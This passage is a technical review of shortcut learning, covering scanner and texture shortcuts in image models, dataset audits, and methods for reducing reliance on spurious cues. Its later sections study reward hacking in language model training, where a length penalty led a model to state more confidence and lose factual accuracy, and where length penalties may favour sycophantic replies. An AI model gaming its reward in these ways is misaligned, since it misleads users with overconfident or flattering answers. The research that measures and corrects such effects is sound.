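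The researchers first corrected the images for broken sensors, noise and other known differences. A network trained to identify the scanner still reached an AUC of 1.0. Its AUC was 0.98 even when the input was only a 3 by 3 millimetre square, as long as the input included all six wavelengths. A network trained to detect the disease reached an AUC of only about 0.77.

In the full dataset, the scanner was almost useless for diagnosis, because about 55% of the people examined on one scanner and 49% on the other had the disease. To turn the scanners' natural fingerprints into a shortcut, Bender and colleagues selected training examples so that the disease was more common among people examined on one scanner.

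In one test, a disease classifier was trained on data in which scanner and disease had a correlation of 0.5. If both scanners and both diagnoses are equally common, one could guess the diagnosis correctly from the scanner alone 75% of the time. The classifier did well on test data with the same correlation, but its performance declined as the correlation weakened and then reversed. It tended to predict disease for images from one scanner and health for images from the other. A classifier trained on balanced data performed steadily throughout.

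Judged by its training data, the classifier may have been right to rely on the scanner. Under standard assumptions (equally common groups whose scores follow bell curves of equal width), an AUC of 0.77 corresponds to an accuracy of about 70%, so the scanner was slightly more predictive than what the network could learn from the tissue. Bias was already evident at a correlation of 0.25, where the scanner is right 62.5% of the time, but the Bayes-optimal classifier would give the scanner some weight even at that correlation. The experiment shows that the classifier fails when the correlation changes, but it does not show that the classifier gave the scanner more weight than the training data justified.

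Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, found that reliance on a shortcut depended on how strongly it correlated with the diagnosis in training. Knopp, Bender and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models*, examined patient sex as a shortcut in photoacoustic images, but in the calf images the scanner left a stronger trace than sex did.

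The correlation can also occur naturally. *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) describes two collections of breast X-rays in which cancer was more common in images from one type of scanner. The rates were 1.2% against 0.3% in one collection and 64.4% against 29.8% in the other. A cancer model's AUC was higher on cases where the scanner pointed to the correct answer than on cases where it pointed to the wrong one, by 0.083 in one collection and 0.102 in the other.

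That gap is evidence of a shortcut, but image quality could account for part of it if cancers are easier to see in images from one scanner. A simple classifier trained to identify the scanner from the cancer model's internal features reached an AUC of 0.68, compared with 0.978 for a network trained on the images themselves. The cancer model had therefore kept some information about the scanner, though much less than the images contain.

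### Noise in place of a physical signal

Scientific instruments can create the same problem. According to Radar Digital's *AI uses noise to analyze X-rays accurately, study indicates* (2026), researchers at Case Western Reserve University trained two networks to estimate the proportions of two crystal phases in a titanium alloy from X-ray diffraction patterns. The relevant information in these patterns is in the Bragg reflections, the bright features that a regular crystal structure produces.

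Two networks were trained first on ordinary photographs and last on the same 250 experimental diffraction patterns. Between those stages, one was also trained on simulated patterns. The two were similarly accurate in conventional tests, but robustness tests and attention maps showed that the network trained without simulations was using background texture and pixel noise, while the other was using the Bragg reflections.

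The background could predict the composition if, for example, both changed during an experiment. It would no longer predict it with a different detector or exposure time. The comparison suggests that the simulations caused the difference between the networks, because they were the only additional stage of training. But two networks are a small sample, and it is unclear how much less accurate either would be on patterns from another laboratory.

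Accuracy alone would not have distinguished the two networks. *Phase Identification in Synchrotron X-ray Diffraction Patterns of Ti–6Al–4V* (2024), an earlier study of the same alloy, trained networks on 3,008 patterns and tested them on 1,100 from another experiment. It reported an average error of at most 0.016 in the proportion of one phase and called the networks remarkably reliable. They may well be, and the separate test set makes the claim more convincing, but the error does not show which part of the pattern a network used.

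### Recognising objects by shape

Networks trained on photographs also depend heavily on texture and local detail. *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot* (Voss, 2026) reports that Biyu J. He's team at New York University compared more than 200 networks with people. The researchers separately altered the overall shape, internal parts and texture of objects such as cats, cars and corn on the cob. When only the overall shape was available, every type of network they tested did worse than people.

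Image models probably rely on texture because it occurs together with the label in millions of training photographs and is more available than shape. Texture is also a useful cue in ordinary photographs, where fur usually belongs to an animal.

Voss describes the gap as structural rather than a problem of data or scale. The number of networks rules out a peculiarity of one design, but the training data could still be the cause. Networks with different designs may have learned from similar photographs, and one suggested remedy is to train on artificial images that force a network to learn shape first.

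The test also puts a network at a disadvantage, because people have seen many silhouettes and drawings, while a network trained on photographs may have seen few. Poor performance on shape alone therefore shows only that the network cannot use shape well under those conditions. To measure how much it relies on texture in an ordinary photograph, researchers would have to use images in which shape and texture conflict.

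### Checking a dataset before training

Most of these discoveries came after someone had trained a model. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration developed G-AUDIT to look for possible shortcuts before training. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes how it scores each recorded attribute of a dataset, such as a patient's age or the year of an image, in two ways.

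G-AUDIT scores each attribute on utility and detectability. Utility measures how much information an attribute gives about the label, so it corresponds to predictivity. Detectability measures how well a network can predict the attribute from the input, which is close to availability. An attribute is risky only if both scores are high. When the disease changes the image, G-AUDIT measures detectability separately for healthy and ill patients, so that an attribute doesn't seem detectable merely because the disease is detectable.

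The table shows the scores for a set of 25,331 images of skin lesions, which models have to classify as malignant or benign.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the image | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Patient's sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

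The riskiest attributes are unrelated to the patient. The images' original height and width were detectable even though the researchers had resized every image to the same dimensions, probably because the original dimensions correlate with the type of camera or the clinic. A shortcut can matter even when its utility score is this small. When the researchers added an artificial mark with similar utility and then reversed its association with the label in the test data, a model's AUC fell by about 0.2. This is roughly the worst case, since the mark was perfectly detectable.

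The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* (2026) describes a model that had learned to associate the marks clinicians draw on skin with malignant lesions. It produced 40% more false positives on images with these marks. Rulers can mislead a model in the same way, because cancer clinics often use them to track a tumour's growth.

Clinical specialty was more predictive than the patient's race or sex in two of three tasks that involved identifying stigmatising language in medical notes. A model that relies on specialty may still treat groups differently. In these data, for example, all the obstetrics patients were female and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black.

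G-AUDIT can only check recorded attributes, so it would miss a ruler unless the dataset's records included which images contained one. A low score also doesn't mean a dataset is fair. Skin colour has no utility in the table, but a model could still do badly on dark skin if it was trained on too few examples.

### Wording in patients' messages

A language model that advises patients can respond to how they write as well as to their symptoms. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina et al., 2025) tested this by altering patients' messages without changing the clinical facts, for instance by adding typing errors and extra spaces or by making the language more hesitant or dramatic. The models' recommendations became less consistent and less accurate, and the models more often advised patients to manage the problem at home.

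The researchers made these changes themselves, as in the tests with distractors, but the changes imitate differences between real patients. Someone who is anxious or writing in a second language might get worse advice for the same symptoms. Tone can be relevant, since a doctor may learn something from how a patient describes pain, but a typing error is little reason to advise someone to stay at home.

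### When an indirect cue is useful

A cue can improve a model's predictions even if it neither causes the answer nor is part of what the model is meant to detect. Zhao and colleagues point out that a model can identify a hard-to-see spatula because people often use one when cooking. Drenkow and colleagues likewise accept attributes that matter to the task and leave experts to decide which ones are legitimate.

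In both mammography collections, the odds of cancer were about four times as high for one type of scanner as for the other. The best classifier for either collection would use the scanner type, and doing so would still help it on the other collection. If a hospital always sends its high-risk patients to the same scanner, ignoring the scanner makes predictions worse.

The argument depends on the correlation staying stable. If the hospital starts using that scanner for everyone, the model will overestimate the risk for many healthy women. Hospitals often replace equipment and change procedures, so developers would have to keep checking the correlation, which they can do only if they know the model uses it.

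A stable cue can also lead a doctor to count the same evidence twice. Suppose patients sent to this scanner have four times the odds of cancer, and the model's score already reflects this. If the doctor adjusts for it again, the odds rise by a factor of 16 instead of 4. A score based only on the tissue is less accurate on its own but easier to combine with other evidence.

*RoentMod* (2026) used an image generator to add one disease to chest X-rays that showed none, and existing models then gave higher scores for other diseases too. Because some diseases tend to occur together, this is reasonable if the scores are meant to estimate how likely a patient is to have each disease. If they are meant to report what is visible in the image, it is an error, unless the generator also added something that looks like a second disease.

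### Limits of case reports

Case reports cannot show how common shortcuts are. A model that fails for a surprising reason makes a better paper than one that uses the expected features, so failures are probably overrepresented. The finding that three COVID-19 datasets had no sharpness or contrast shortcuts is a rare published negative result, and it appeared alongside a positive one.

The explanations can also be wrong. Many cases rely on maps that highlight the influential parts of an image, but these maps don't show which features the model uses there. *Mask of Truth* (2025) tested networks by hiding different parts of medical images. The effect on performance gave strong evidence of shortcuts for chest X-rays but no sign of them for glaucoma. The maps could not show whether the glaucoma networks used a shortcut, because a network can rely on the correct region of the eye but use the wrong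 feature within it. Changing a suspected cue and measuring the effect gives better evidence, as Bender and colleagues did by varying the correlation with the scanner.

Few of these cases concern systems in routine use. Most of the models were research prototypes, and G-AUDIT examines datasets instead of deployed products. Hospitals may catch some shortcuts before they adopt a model, or may use models whose shortcuts nobody has looked for. Clinical trials could help settle this, but according to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, only 7% of 41 randomised trials of machine learning reported details of the models' errors.

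## Trials of methods that reduce reliance on shortcuts

If a change aimed at one mechanism makes a model rely less on a shortcut, that mechanism probably contributed to the problem. Earlier examples include removing weak features from a trained classifier, naming the wanted feature in a prompt, and telling a model to check whether a task is possible. Other remedies change the training data, the loss or part of the network.

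### Weighting the groups

The most direct remedy is to remove the correlation from the training data. If each kind of bird appears equally often on water and on land, the average slope for the background is zero, so the first step of the two-weight bird classifier gives the background a weight of 0 instead of 0.45.

Rebalancing can discard a lot of data. Cutting all four groups in Waterbirds to the size of the smallest, which has 56 images, would leave only 224 images. Developers can instead keep every image and give the groups equal total weight. Each of the 56 images then counts about 21 times as much as before, which makes the network more likely to memorise them.

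Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds to test group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which adjusts the weights during training. Its aim is to find the model h that minimises

max over groups G of R_G(h),

where R_G(h) is the model's average loss on group G. In practice, training keeps raising the weight of the groups with the highest loss. Suppose the two common groups each make up 47.5% of the data and have a loss of 0.05, while the rare groups have losses of 0.9 and 0.6. A change that lowers the 0.9 to 0.5 but doubles the loss on the common groups would raise the average loss from 0.085 to about 0.12. Standard training would reject this change, but group DRO would accept it because the worst loss falls from 0.9 to 0.6.

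Group DRO does little if the network can fit every training image, because the loss is then close to zero in every group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined it with a stronger penalty on large weights or with early stopping.

The success of these methods shows that the imbalance in the data matters. It is weaker evidence about the mechanism, since balanced groups would remove the shortcut's advantage whether the cause was gradient starvation, the size of the feature or a weight penalty. The methods also require someone to label the background of every training image.

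### Finding the groups from early predictions

Just Train Twice (JTT) uses the model's own errors instead of group labels for training. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, describe its steps:

1. Train a standard model for a limited number of epochs.
2. Collect the training examples that it gets wrong.
3. Add extra copies of those examples and train a new model on the enlarged set.

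Repeating the first model's errors in the new training set works if those errors are mostly examples where the shortcut fails, as the XOR theorem predicts. Suppose the background matches the bird in 950 of 1,000 photographs, and the first model gets the other 50 wrong. If each of those 50 appears 19 times in the new training set, the background matches the bird in half of that set.

The first model's training must stop at the right moment, because a model trained for too long makes no errors to collect. If the model gets only 25 of the 50 photographs wrong, each of those must appear 37 times to balance the background. If most of the 25 happened to show birds at dusk, the copies would turn dusk into a new shortcut.

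Yang and colleagues found that JTT often missed examples in this way. Their own method, SPARE, looks at how strongly the model favours an answer, as well as whether the answer is right. They prove that early in the training of a two-layer network, the contributions of the two features grow in proportion to

core feature: size² × share of examples in the class

shortcut: size² × (share of examples that have it in this class − share that have it in the other class).

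When the two kinds of bird are equally common and the features have size 1, these are 0.5 and 0.475 − 0.025 = 0.45, the same as the weights after one step of the two-weight classifier. A waterbird therefore scores 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95 on water and 0.5 − 0.45 = 0.05 on land. Both scores are on the correct side of zero, but they are far enough apart to make the groups easy to separate.

SPARE trains a network for an epoch or two, sorts each class into clusters by the network's output, and then trains while sampling more often from the small clusters. On Waterbirds, it raised worst-group accuracy from 62.6% to 91.6%. This supports the claim that networks learn the shortcut early, since clusters based on early output would otherwise not match the groups.

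Yang and colleagues also looked for shortcuts that nobody had deliberately added to the data. In a set of ImageNet photographs, the clusters showed that a network associated green leaves with insects and mistook frogs on leaves for insects. SPARE raised accuracy on those frogs from 80.8% to 92.3%, while average accuracy fell from 96.0% to 95.4%. The percentages for the frogs are consistent with a group of 26 photographs, which would mean that SPARE corrected a net three of them.

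### Retraining the last layer

In Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), developers train a network in the standard way, then freeze every layer except the last and fit a new last layer on data with balanced groups. Refitting can change how much weight the network gives to the features it already computes, but it cannot create new features.

In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, DFR reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.4% on Waterbirds, about the same as the 89.9% of group DRO, which trains the whole network. The standard network must therefore have represented the birds well enough to classify them, but relied too little on that information. It may not have learned this from Waterbirds, because researchers usually start with a network already trained on ImageNet, which contains many images of birds.

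DFR does less well when the earlier layers lack the necessary information. On UrbanCars, where both the background and a nearby object are shortcuts, it reached only 44.5%, compared with 75.2% for group DRO. In Du's experiment with digits and vehicles, retraining the last layer likewise recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, measured how much each part of a network contributes to its reliance on shortcuts. They trained some blocks of layers on images with a shortcut and the others on clean images, then tested the whole network on clean images. The blocks trained at the same time, so each could adapt to the others.

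Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network has an error rate of 10% when all its layers learn from clean images and 40% when they all learn from images with the shortcut. If the earlier layers learn from images with the shortcut and only the last layer learns from clean ones, the error rate is 22%. Of the 30-point increase, 12 points come from core features that the earlier layers have lost, which Tsoy and Konstantinov call forgetting. The other 18 points come from the last layer's use of the shortcut.

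They applied this to four network designs and three datasets, including Waterbirds. No single block caused all the damage. Early layers contributed mostly by encoding the shortcut, and deeper layers by forgetting the core feature. The effects of individual blocks generally did not add up to the total, so interactions between layers mattered too. The pattern also varied with the dataset and the design, which is evidence against a general rule about which layers to retrain.

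A full last layer may also have more freedom than it needs. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, propose a smaller correction called MARLA. They run a trained network on held-out examples and give each example a weight proportional to

exp(γ × (1 − p)),

where p is the probability the network gave to the correct label. With γ = 4, an example with a p of 0.05 counts about 43 times as much as one with a p of 0.99. MARLA then finds the few directions in which the network's internal features vary most across the weighted examples, and learns a correction to the scores that can use only those directions. With five directions and two classes, the correction has 10 adjustable numbers, whereas the last layer of a ResNet-50 has about 4,100.

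On Waterbirds, MARLA reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.1%, compared with 82.0% for a version that could adjust the whole last layer. In artificial data with several minority groups that each needed a different direction, worst-group accuracy recovered only when MARLA used at least as many directions as there were such groups. Choosing directions by unweighted variance did not help. The correction therefore works when the errors share a few directions and the network already represents the information needed to fix them.

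### Penalising large outputs

Spectral decoupling is aimed at gradient starvation. Pezeshki and colleagues replace the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs, so the loss for one example becomes

log(1 + e^(−margin)) + (λ/2) × score²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The first term alone always rewards a larger margin. With λ = 0.1, the total is lowest at a margin of about 1.6, and training pushes larger margins back down.

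In the two-weight bird classifier, the margin is the bird's weight plus the background's weight when the two agree, and the bird's weight minus the background's when they conflict. Every photograph can have a margin of 1.6 only if the bird's weight is 1.6 and the background's is zero. Both kinds of photograph push the background's weight towards zero, because the margin is too large when the bird and background agree and too small when they conflict. If they never conflicted, the penalty would not favour the bird over the background.

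In the experiment with two classes of points in a plane, the spectral decoupling penalty restored the curved boundary, which other forms of regularisation had failed to do. Pezeshki and colleagues also tested the penalty on handwritten digits whose colour matched the label 85% of the time in training but 10% of the time in the test. A quarter of the labels were wrong, so a model that used only shape could score at most 75%. On the test, the model scored 23.7% with standard training and 68.4% with spectral decoupling.

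The network trained with the penalty still learned colour. When the researchers removed the digits, leaving only colour, both networks scored 9.4%, which shows that both still followed it. But the network trained with the penalty was less confident, so shape determined its answer when colour and shape were both present. This supports the idea that an overconfident shortcut keeps a network from using other features.

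The standard network's preference for colour suited its training data, where colour was more reliable than shape. Pezeshki and colleagues also used the test conditions to choose the penalty's strength. A developer who did not know that the colours would reverse would have had no reason to choose the same strength.

On celebrity faces, where hair colour is correlated with gender, a penalty on the network's outputs raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2% and lowered average accuracy from 94.6% to 91.6%. This version of the penalty had four settings, tuned separately for the two hair colours. The main comparison did not include a Waterbirds result. There is also reason for caution in the analysis of the neural tangent kernel, where large clusters kept an advantage even with a penalty on outputs.

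### Waterbirds results and the price of labels

According to Gourabathina and colleagues, the original JTT paper reported a worst-group accuracy of 86.7% on Waterbirds. The table compares the methods in two later evaluations. In the 2026 evaluation, the researchers had no group labels even for choosing settings, so they chose settings by accuracy on the worse of the two classes.

| Method | 2024 comparison by Yang and colleagues | 2026 comparison by Gourabathina and colleagues, no group labels |
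|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 62.6% | 69.1% |
| JTT | 83.1% | 71.2% |
| Group DRO | 89.9% | not included |
| DFR | 90.4% | 89.0% |
| SPARE | 91.6% | not included |
| MARLA | not included | 90.1% |

JTT lost most of its advantage without group labels to guide its settings. On celebrity faces, its worst-group accuracy was 48.3%, compared with 57.6% for standard training. On records of heart patients, JTT reduced worst-group accuracy from 93.3% to 67.2%. Methods that supposedly need no group labels may still depend on them to decide when to stop training or how many copies of misclassified examples to make.

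The best methods now score roughly 89% to 92% on Waterbirds, a range too narrow to show much about which is better. An ensemble method reached 91.0% in the 2026 evaluation, slightly above MARLA, while MARLA did better on celebrity faces.

Labelling only some groups can also lead a method to choose a model that does worse on the others. Suppose one model has error rates of 10% and 20% on two labelled groups and 15% on an unlabelled one, while another has rates of 12%, 14% and 40%. A method that minimises the worst labelled error rate would choose the second model. Gourabathina and colleagues prove that group DRO can make an unlabelled group worse off in this way, but not that it always does. In their tests on toxic comments with labels for one identity at a time, group DRO still raised worst-group accuracy across all identities from 48.0% to between 62.9% and 66.7%.

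Ignoring a useful shortcut usually lowers average accuracy. On chest X-rays, MARLA raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 75.3%, but average accuracy fell from 88.6% to 79.6%. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends partly on how common difficult cases are in use. If one model is right on 99% of ordinary photographs and 60% of unusual ones, and another is right on 92% of both, the second makes fewer errors overall only when more than about 18% of photographs are unusual. A hospital may accept lower average accuracy even when difficult cases are rarer than that, if errors in the worst group are especially harmful.

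### Finding shortcuts in text

*UNMASK* presents a method designed to work without knowing the shortcut in advance. A language model reads unlabelled training texts and proposes surface patterns, such as whether a sentence contains "never", each written as a small program that returns true or false. The method keeps patterns that are linked to a label in one part of the data and again in another, then applies the check for misleading cues described earlier.

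A language model next edits each text to remove a suspected cue without changing the meaning. If the probability of the associated label then falls consistently, the classifier was relying on the cue. In a manual check of 100 edits, 94 preserved the correct label.

The paper tested classifiers that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or neither. The edits confirmed that BERT, a language model from 2018, relied on nine of ten patterns in the data, and that RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, relied on six. In one of the ten patterns, the first sentence contains "always" or "every" and the second contains "never" or "no". This pattern was strongly associated with contradiction, but neither model relied on it, so a strong correlation in the data is not enough to predict reliance.

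The edits have limits as a test. They showed no reliance on sentiment words in film reviews, and *UNMASK* treats this result as correct because those words are part of the task. But an edit that removes "wonderful" and keeps the review positive must express the praise another way, so the prediction would probably stay the same even if the classifier relied heavily on such words. The edits can also remove several cues at once, so each cue's effect may be smaller than it appears.

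The same programs can sort texts into groups for retraining. On toxic comments, DFR with these groups raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, slightly above the 70.1% reported for groups labelled by hand. Average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. The programs found cues for six of the eight demographic identities in the benchmark, but not for "male" or "female".

DFR did not help with comparing sentences. For BERT, it lowered accuracy on ordinary examples by 3.4 points without making the model more robust. *UNMASK* attributes this to freezing all but the last layer, which makes sentence structure harder to reweight. A better method for this task trains the main model together with a simple model that sees only the shortcuts, so that the main model has to learn what the shortcuts cannot explain. This raised BERT's accuracy by 12.6 points, to 65.0%, on a test where shared words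 often point to the wrong answer.

### Moving from one shortcut to another

Suppressing one shortcut can make a model rely more on another. The UrbanCars dataset shows this clearly because its images contain two misleading cues, the background and an object near the car, such as a fireplug or a cow. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy a model loses when each cue points to the wrong answer.

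| Method | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| JTT, first model trained for one epoch | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 |
| JTT, first model trained for two epochs | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 |
| SPARE | 5.3 | 3.1 | 8.9 |

Training JTT's first model for one more epoch reduced the harm from the object but nearly tripled the harm from the background. SPARE reduced both, so this tradeoff is not inevitable. The size of the tradeoff is uncertain, though, because the loss of 8.9 points implies a worst-group accuracy of about 88%, while Yang and colleagues report 76.9% elsewhere in the paper.

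Reward models have many such cues, including length, tone and agreement. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a language model with 3 billion weights against a public reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for every token. They used three penalty strengths and repeated each run four times.

| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
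| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right from wrong answers (AUC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model became more confident and its factual accuracy fell. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so testing only those would not have revealed the problem. Reinforcement learning without the penalty changed neither confidence nor factual accuracy, which suggests the penalty was the cause.

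Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as a shift of optimisation pressure from length to confidence. Part of it may have a simpler explanation, which is that a model can shorten its answers by dropping phrases such as "I'm not certain, but", and may also drop useful steps. The experiment shows that the penalty had this side effect but does not separate the two explanations.

Their theory shows how such a shift can occur even if the reward for confidence stays the same. Suppose length and confidence both follow bell curves with a variance of 1 in a language model's answers, the reward model gives each a weight of 1, and the penalty for moving away from the starting model also has a strength of 1. Ideal training then raises average confidence by

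weight on confidence + correlation × weight on length.

The table shows what happens when developers remove the reward for length.

| Correlation of length and confidence before training | Rise in confidence with length rewarded | Rise after removing that reward |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| +0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

If longer answers tend to be less confident, the reward for length limits how much confidence rises, and removing that reward doubles the rise. The reward model is the same in every row, so testing it on a fixed set of answers cannot show which result to expect.

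Lamparth and colleagues classify the possible outcomes by whether the answers really improve and whether another shortcut changes.

| True quality | Other shortcuts stay the same | Another shortcut changes |
|---|---|---|
| Improves | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Gets worse | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Correcting a reward can lead to success, success with a side effect, substitution or overcorrection. A proof shows that all four can produce identical results on a fixed test set, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer in it. Developers can tell these outcomes apart by comparing language models trained with the original and the corrected reward, but they have to measure true quality and list the other shortcuts they want to track, so an unlisted shortcut could still go unnoticed.

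Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published remedies and found all this evidence for none of them. True quality fell in at least one setting with five of the remedies, including two in tests that Lamparth and colleagues ran themselves. Studies of another twelve reported better answers after optimisation but did not fully measure the other shortcuts. Studies of the rest did not measure the quality of the optimised answers.

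One retested remedy had reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across all answers, but pooling answers to different questions hid an overcorrection. Among answers to the same question, four leading reward models now preferred shorter ones, and in three of them this preference was stronger than the original bias toward longer ones.

Lamparth and colleagues also examined 14,375 responses that eight models gave to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault. Responses that supported the person were about 125 characters shorter on average than those that did not. A length penalty could therefore favour sycophancy, although sycophancy did not change significantly in their training experiment.

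### Editing what a reward model represents

In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to remove a reward model's preference for formatting without retraining the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features correspond to something recognisable, such as the asterisks that mark bold text.

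The researchers generated 500 pairs of answers with the same words, one formatted and one plain. They looked for features that were consistently more active in the formatted version and set the ten best candidates to zero whenever the reward model scored an answer. Most of the leading candidates were in early layers, which fits Tsoy and Konstantinov's finding that early layers mostly encode the shortcut.

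The table shows averages for six reward models choosing between a correct and an incorrect answer. It also includes a cruder edit, which subtracts the average difference between formatted and plain answers from the model's activity.

| Which answer is better formatted | No edit | *SteerRM* | Subtracting the average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct one | 88.1% | 83.0% | 41.7% |
| Neither | 74.2% | 73.1% | 52.1% |
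| The incorrect one | 46.2% | 53.5% | 60.8% |

The edit raised scores by 7.3 points when formatting favoured the wrong answer and lowered them by 5.1 points when formatting favoured the right one, as one would expect from weakening a shortcut. But formatting still made a difference of about 30 points after the edit, compared with 42 before, so most of the bias remained.

The cruder edit made the reward models much worse at judging content. It also reversed the bias in two of them, which were right about 20% of the time when the correct answer was better formatted and 81% of the time when the incorrect answer was. A large gain on the hardest comparisons, where the incorrect answer is better formatted, can therefore be a sign of overcorrection.

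Both edits require someone to name the bias first. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes CausalRM, a reward model that doesn't require this. It divides its representation of an answer into two parts and calculates the reward from only one of them. Training removes information about human preferences from the other part and requires the two parts together to preserve the original representation.

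To test CausalRM, the researchers added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers in the training data and 20% of the rejected ones. In tests where the phrase no longer indicated the better answer, a standard reward model was 11.4 points less accurate than one trained without the added phrases. CausalRM lost only 1.7 points. Its rewards also varied less with answer length, and a language model trained against it solved 74.0% of mathematical problems, compared with 67.8% for one trained against the standard reward model.

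It is unclear why CausalRM ignored the phrase. The phrase predicted human preferences in the training data, so removing information about preferences from the unused part should, if anything, push that information into the part that determines the reward. A limit on how much information the part that determines the reward can carry may have helped. The bias tests covered only length and this phrase, so they do not show whether CausalRM would also resist a shift towards confidence like the one that followed the length penalty.
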